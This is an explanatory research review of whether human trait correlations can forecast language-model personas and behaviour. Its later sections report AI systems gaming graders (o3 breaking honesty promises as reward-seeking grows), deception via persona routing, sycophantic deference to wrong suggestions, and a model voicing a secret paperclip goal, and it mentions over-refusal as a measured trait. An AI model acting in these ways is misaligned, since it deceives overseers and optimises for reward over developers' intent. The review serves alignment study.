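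However, the analysis pooled messages from all four topics. A message about grief shows that the conversation is therapy-like, and such conversations have a different average position from coding ones. The high figure may therefore reflect differences between conversations more than changes within them. The message accounted for only 10 percent of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

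A researcher could test the two explanations of persona drift by ending a long emotional conversation with an ordinary coding question. The Assistant persona should return at once if each message selects a persona afresh, but the drift should persist for a while if it is more like a mood.

Distance from the Assistant is also weak evidence of which persona has replaced it. In a related experiment, Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. Models that started further from the Assistant complied more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing demons complied more than models playing angels, though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

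### Do models differ from one another as people do?

Researchers can also treat each model as one respondent and look for trait structure across models. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

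By contrast, the average absolute value was only 0.31 across the people that GPT-4o simulated from interviews. So the same traits can be fairly distinct from one another across one model's personas but almost identical across models.

Training may explain the collapse. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. In PERSIST, larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. If models differ mainly in how far they have moved towards desirable answers, their scores on all the desirable traits will rise and fall together.

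Another explanation is that models differ in how they use the rating scale. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this kind of response bias in 56 models.

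Their method compares forward items, such as "I worry about things", with reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 and 2. A respondent who answers 4 to both is probably just inclined to choose high numbers. For each respondent,

trait = 3 + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − 3.

The first respondent has a trait score of 4 and no bias. The second has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

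Respondents with high forward averages will have low reverse averages if respondents differ mostly in the trait, and high reverse averages if they differ mostly in bias. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to make noise negligible, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, which gives shares of 9 and 84 percent. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models.

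This does not mean that 84 percent of the variation in models' neuroticism scores is bias. Questionnaires reverse the scoring of reverse items, so much of the bias cancels. If a share *p* of the items is reversed, the final score is

trait + (1 − 2*p*) × bias.

The neuroticism scale had 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so only a tenth of each model's bias remained in its score. By this calculation, bias accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the scores, again ignoring noise. On a questionnaire with no reverse items, it would account for 84 percent.

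Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. Models answered consistently on those with few or no reverse items, but consistency fell to about zero when forward and reverse items were balanced. More capable models had less bias. The ten proprietary models were as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

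### A questionnaire made for models

The questions in human questionnaires might be the wrong ones for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things chat models do, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors reappeared in separate halves of the data and had high internal reliability.

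The self-reports were nevertheless almost unrelated to the models' behavior. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. On average, a model's self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09. Random error in the ratings cannot explain the low correlation, since the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models.

The mismatch between the models' self-reports and human ratings was clearest for guardedness. The raters were more consistent about guardedness than about any other factor, but their ratings correlated with self-reports at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero.

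Some items asked models directly about a tendency, and others asked what they would do in a short scenario. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

A model's familiarity with well-known human questionnaires may add to the problem. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found strong signs that 21 models had been trained on popular questionnaires. A model that recognizes a test may have learned which scores are desirable.

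### What comparisons between models can and cannot rule out

None of these results refutes the population argument, because it concerns the personas inside a model, and the studies questioned each model only in its default voice. This is like studying the people of 244 countries by interviewing one official spokesperson from each. Whether the spokespeople all sound alike or differ mainly in how they fill in forms, their answers don't show how traits combine among the citizens.

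Response bias is also less of a problem for correlations across the personas of one model. A model that always chooses answers half a point too high raises every persona's score by the same amount, which changes the averages but not the correlations. The bias would distort the correlations only if it varied from persona to persona.

The studies rule out some inferences. A correlation across released models, such as the weak one between alignment tests across OpenAI's models, can't be used as a substitute for a correlation across personas. A model that scores as agreeable doesn't necessarily have the other qualities of agreeable people. Developers have to observe a model's behavior to learn how guarded or deferential it is.

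They also weaken the questionnaire evidence that Dark Triad traits spread in training. If most of the items describe dark conduct, a model that had merely learned to agree more often would score higher on all three traits. Comparing forward-scored and reverse-scored items would show how much of the apparent spread came from this tendency to agree.

### Separating the two effects in one study

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, estimated effects within and between models from the same data. They tested 11 models under 27 combinations of random seed, system prompt and temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words). The models completed a Big Five questionnaire or answered questions about a particular task, such as whether they intended to follow a cautious strategy in a card game. They then did the task. The researchers fitted this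 equation:

behaviour = constant + within slope × (self-report − model's average self-report) + between slope × model's average self-report + error.

The within slope shows what happens when one model's self-report is higher than usual for that model. The between slope compares models with higher average self-reports to models with lower ones. Both slopes are in standard deviations.

| Self-report and behaviour | Within a model | Between models |
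|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and caution in a card game | −0.05 | +0.63 |
| Openness and lack of implicit bias | +0.01 | −0.96 |
| Intention to follow a card strategy and following it | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| Attitude to a policy on confidence and following it | +0.47 | +0.14 |
| Intention to follow a policy on bias and following it | −0.63 | −0.03 |

Only slopes of at least 0.24 in either direction are statistically significant. Based on the first row, a company choosing between models could expect the more neurotic one to take fewer risks, but a developer who changed one model's settings and saw its neuroticism score rise should expect no change in its caution.

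Neither figure in that row is very reliable. With only 11 models, the between slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.05, and openness predicted more implicit bias, although the researchers had expected it to predict less. When the researchers repeated the same settings in a new conversation, the two neuroticism scores correlated at only 0.10. Most of the variation behind the within slope was therefore noise, which cannot predict behaviour.

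The scoring method would make the slope in the last row negative even if behaviour never changed, so the slope doesn't show that models that intend to be fair become more biased. The behaviour score measures how well a model followed the policy named in the questionnaire, which was either to categorize people without bias or to respond quickly and intuitively. Models endorsed the first policy more strongly but gave stereotyped answers under both, and such answers count as failing to follow the first policy and as following the second. When the researchers compared matched pairs using the raw bias scores, only a weak correlation of 0.16 remained.

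Kocielnik and colleagues also found that answering a questionnaire can change a model's later behaviour. In one task, a model judged a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and judged the dilemma again. Models changed their answers in 55 percent of cases in a fresh conversation, but in only 17 percent when they had just completed the Big Five questionnaire, which did not mention the task. This is variation within one Assistant, and an evaluator could easily mistake it for a stable trait.

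Differences between models accounted for 24 to 52 percent of the variance in Big Five scores in this study, compared with 3 percent in the study of 244 models. These shares depend on which models a study includes and what else it allows to vary, so neither figure applies to language models in general.

Finally, the researchers gave each model 30 personas to play, so that variation within a model included differences between personas, the kind of variation the population argument depends on. The personas made openness scores far more repeatable, raising the correlation between conversations from 0.01 to 0.61. Big Five scores still did not predict what the personas did. Even for the questions about particular tasks, only two of the 11 models showed a clear positive link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations.

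This is a reason to be careful with the questionnaire evidence that traits vary together across personas. But the personas were people such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a television set designer, and their descriptions included little about honesty or caution. A stronger test would use personas described as cheats or as honest people and count their lies.

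## What can shape a model's behaviour that no human population contains?

A test with personas described as cheats or as honest people would still measure only what the personas do. Even if the test went well, and training mostly selects among personas whose traits combine as they do in people, a model's behaviour could depend on something outside its personas, on what the rewards happen to strengthen, on non-human characters, or on abilities and circumstances that no person has had.

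### Does anything act besides the personas?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an AI system's goals come from. On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might stop in an unfamiliar situation. On the operating-system view, the model has no goals and runs a simulation in which only the characters have them. Human data would be most useful if the operating-system view were right, whereas under the shoggoth view they would describe only the character the model plays.

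The router view falls between these two. Post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to present, and every answer still sounds like some persona. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism might try different personas until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

A router could also make a model deceptive even if none of its personas is dishonest. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as a version of Alice who lies. Or it might write as Alice most of the time but switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics, and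 Bob would be telling the truth when he denied knowing what happened.

Users would see the same answers whether Alice had become a liar or the router had switched to Bob. If Alice had become a liar, human data would predict more lying on other subjects, but switching to Bob makes no persona less honest. Forecasts from between-person correlations work best when the same persona appears in training and in later conversations, and a router can select a different persona for each.

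In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the Assistant's preferred task even while writing the user's words. The two tasks in that example were a question about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. Marks and colleagues found the same bias across 50 versions, which they made by pairing five tasks the model prefers with five it avoids and swapping which coin result led to which task.

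Each view can explain this result. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the model writes. Or the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues think the experiment is evidence only against extreme views that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor.

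Post-training hardly requires any agency outside the personas, which is a good reason to expect little of it. A base model can already write as characters who pursue goals in many kinds of situation. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which an assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit these conversations than building new goal-directed machinery. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

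Post-trained models still behave like base models when the text doesn't look like a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as if they came from a programmer's notebook file. This would be odd for an agent with steady goals of its own.

But the argument from simplicity gets weaker as developers do more post-training. Neural networks that started with random settings have learned to play chess at a superhuman level from rewards alone, with no characters to build on. Marks and colleagues expect much more post-training to create more opportunities for agency outside the personas. Although post-training grew substantially in 2025, they did not notice personas becoming a worse guide to behaviour.

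### Rewards select answers

Reinforcement learning does involve selection in an exact sense, but what it selects are answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat all of a model's possible answers as a population. Each training step makes some answers more probable and others less. Let ω be an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and let *s* be how strongly the answer shows some trait, such as flattery. Then

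change in average trait = Cov(ω, *s*) + average of (ω × change in *s*).

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. If the scores do not change, the new average is the old average of ω × *s*. Because ω averages 1, subtracting the old average of *s* leaves the covariance.

The last term of the Price equation is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. All change in such a trait is therefore selection among answers. This holds even if training makes Ana, Ben and Cara each copy one more piece of homework, because each student's copied answers become more probable. So a developer who shows that the equation fits a training run has not shown that training selected among personas.

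The equation does explain how a trait can spread when nobody rewards it. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and propose it as a mechanism for emergent misalignment. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer supposedly suggested by another person. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10 to 90 percent of the time across runs. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

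An invented example shows why the accuracy of the suggestions matters. Suppose a model copies the suggestion in half of its answers and calculates the other half itself, getting 40 percent of those calculations right. One training step makes every correct answer 10 percent more probable and the wrong answers less probable to compensate.

| | Suggestions right 80% of the time | Suggestions right 20% of the time |
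|---|---|---|
| Copied and correct | 40% of answers | 10% of answers |
| Calculated and correct | 20% of answers | 20% of answers |
| ω for correct answers | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| ω for wrong answers | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Copying after the step | 52.5% | 49.3% |

The same model becomes more inclined to copy in one case and less inclined in the other, depending on the suggestions the developer put in the questions. A psychologist who knew exactly how copying and arithmetic skill correlate in people could not predict from that alone which would happen.

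But the Price equation does not replace the population argument. It is true by definition, so the close match that Soubki and colleagues found between its estimates and the measured changes shows that they estimated the terms well. It also can't forecast the effect of a training step, because calculating ω requires the model from after that step. In conversations unlike the training tasks, ω depends on how the change spreads through the network, which personas may partly determine. A model rewarded for following suggestions might become a more deferential character in general. Human data on deference could then help predict what else changes.

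Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes a similar approach with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. If a misaligned trait becomes more common, the developer could try to remove the pressure responsible. Such forecasts would be based on the training tasks and the model's own answers rather than on correlations among people.

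Training may also select units smaller than personas. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a model's behaviour and can gain or lose influence in training. One such pattern might be looking for what a test checks before writing any code. Training could strengthen this pattern in an otherwise honest assistant without giving it the other traits of a person who cheats.

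### Models that play to the grader

Reward-seeking is one such pattern. A reward-seeking model predicts what its grader will reward and uses that prediction to guide its behaviour. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's wishes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models came from earlier and later points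 in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Point in training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to describe two authorities in conflict, because in early trials with documents that described only one, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

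The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and an invented European law, preferences changed comparatively little. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

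These results make a fixed table of trait correlations less useful. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model that works harder to finish its tasks will also be less honest. For the later version of o3, the answer depends on what the model predicts the grader will reward, so correlations measured under one grader could have the opposite sign under another.

Reward-seeking could well start with a pattern the model learned from people, as a defender of the population argument might point out. Some students, for example, care only about what will be in the exam. But developers can't use such examples to predict how far training will strengthen reward-seeking, because no person's character has formed through millions of separately graded tasks.

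According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, widely applicable patterns may do well because training reinforces them in more circumstances. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

Suppose a model starts out reasoning about the grader in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and otherwise uses a habit specific to that kind of task. Both approaches succeed, and each training example makes every approach that works on it 1 percent stronger. With 1,000 examples of a single kind of task, both grow equally and reasoning about the grader remains rare. If the examples are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, with no change to the characters in the training text, each habit grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7. Reasoning about the grader grows by a factor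 of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and ends up nearly eight times as common as the habit.

Heavy reinforcement learning does not always have this result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, and most of their tests involved code.

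The population of personas from pretraining also limits what rewards can do at first. In a toy simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not increase if none of the possible answers showed it, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the starting model shapes what reinforcement learning strengthens. A developer could therefore use human data to choose a good starting character. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that this character can still change a lot, because reinforcement learning may use as much computation as pretraining, on very different data. If so, human correlations should be a better guide early in reinforcement learning than later.

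### Characters who are not human

A base model's population also includes robots, chatbots and the computers of science fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a goal that is common in stories about AI takeover and that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. The model seems to have supplied the kind of secret an AI in a story would have.

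These characters may influence the Assistant out of proportion to their number, because a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Suppose that 90 percent of the characters in a corpus are people, among whom competence and ruthlessness are unrelated. The other 10 percent are AIs who average two standard deviations higher on both traits but otherwise vary in the same way. The covariance across all the characters is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.36, and the variance of each trait is 1.36, so the correlation is 0.36 / 1.36, or 0.26, whereas a survey of people would find no correlation.

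Developers can change this population. If they added an equal number of AI characters who were just as competent but unusually kind, with ruthlessness two standard deviations below the human average, the correlation would return to zero. Tice and colleagues tried something similar in 2026 by editing pretraining text. According to Marks and colleagues, adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made it better. Africa and Irving of Resolution report that removing discussion of AI from the text can also improve alignment. They cite another 2026 study, by Minder and colleagues, in which writing the Assistant into 10 percent of small models' pretraining documents worked better than introducing it between pretraining and post-training.

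A developer can also directly link two traits that no survey of people would find linked, such as misalignment and a love of owls. The developer first trains and then freezes an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that makes a model misaligned. Next, the developer trains the underlying model to say that it loves owls while the adapter is attached and to behave normally while it is detached, and then discards the adapter. In exploratory tests on a small Qwen model, the resulting model behaved normally until further training on bad financial advice made it misaligned, and then it usually named the owl as its favourite animal. Two other kinds of bad advice had the same effect, though less reliably.

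Similar training can weaken the link between giving bad advice and being broadly misaligned. In the same exploratory work, a model was repeatedly trained to behave normally on unrelated questions while a harmful adapter was attached. This cut the broad misalignment caused by later training on bad medical advice by more than half, but reduced the bad medical advice itself by less than a fifth. Developers can therefore partly control how strongly the two are linked, at least in small models.

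People wrote most fictional AIs and usually gave them human motives. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in an AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Human data may therefore apply to many of these characters, particularly data on how readers judge characters in fiction. The data apply less well to the traits developers want most. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being turned off or modified, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Few characters of any kind have these traits, so a model has little text from which to learn which other traits accompany them. Newer models also train on text about earlier chatbots, which makes AI characters a growing part of the population of personas.

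### Beyond the human range

Correlations among people come from people of human ability living human lives. Statisticians know a mild version of this problem as range restriction. Suppose that scores in an entrance test correlate at 0.5 with later marks across all applicants, but a university admits only high scorers, whose scores vary half as much. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among the admitted students is

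*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.25 / √0.8125 = 0.28,

where *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The slope of the line is the same in both groups. A researcher who knows how widely the applicants' scores vary can therefore recover the 0.5.

The correction works because some applicants did have low scores, so researchers could in principle check whether the line continues. Nobody can do this for people far more capable than any who have lived. Suppose that people of average ability tell six lies a week, and that each additional standard deviation of ability goes with one fewer lie. At eight standard deviations above average, the line predicts minus two lies a week. The real relationship must bend somewhere, but researchers cannot tell from human data where or in which direction.

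Whether a more capable model would lie more or less depends on why capability and honesty are correlated in people, and the same survey data could fit at least two explanations. Capable people might lie less because they rarely need to, which could be even truer of a more capable model. Or they might lie less because the capable people around them would catch them, which wouldn't apply to a model whose lies nobody can detect.

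Even if the relationship between two traits is perfectly linear, predictions become less certain further from the average. If the traits correlate at 0.3 in a sample of 300 people, the slope has a standard error of about 0.055. For a person two standard deviations above average on the first trait, this adds about ±0.2 standard deviations of uncertainty to the expected average on the second. For a model 20 standard deviations above average, it adds about ±2.2 standard deviations.

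Africa and Irving argue that the structure a model learns in pretraining reflects how people of human ability behave. A superintelligent model may also vary along a fairly small number of dimensions, but they argue that these cannot be the ones learned in pretraining. The superhuman characters in the training text are mostly fictional, so a model that extrapolates from that text may be relying on what novelists imagined.

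Africa and Irving reply to this worry that the result of training depends on the path it takes. Developers use one version of a model to produce training data for the next, so the starting character can influence the final one, even if the final model resembles no person. Human data would then help developers choose a starting character, but not predict the final one. Africa and Irving do not know whether the path between the two stays predictable once models pass human level. Beyond that level, they expect the training signal to come from procedures in which models help supervise other models.

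Developers could test part of this with existing models by measuring how traits correlate across each model's personas and checking whether the correlations change as models become more capable. If the correlation between cheating and lying weakens steadily with each successive model, that trend would be a better guide to the next model than surveys of people.
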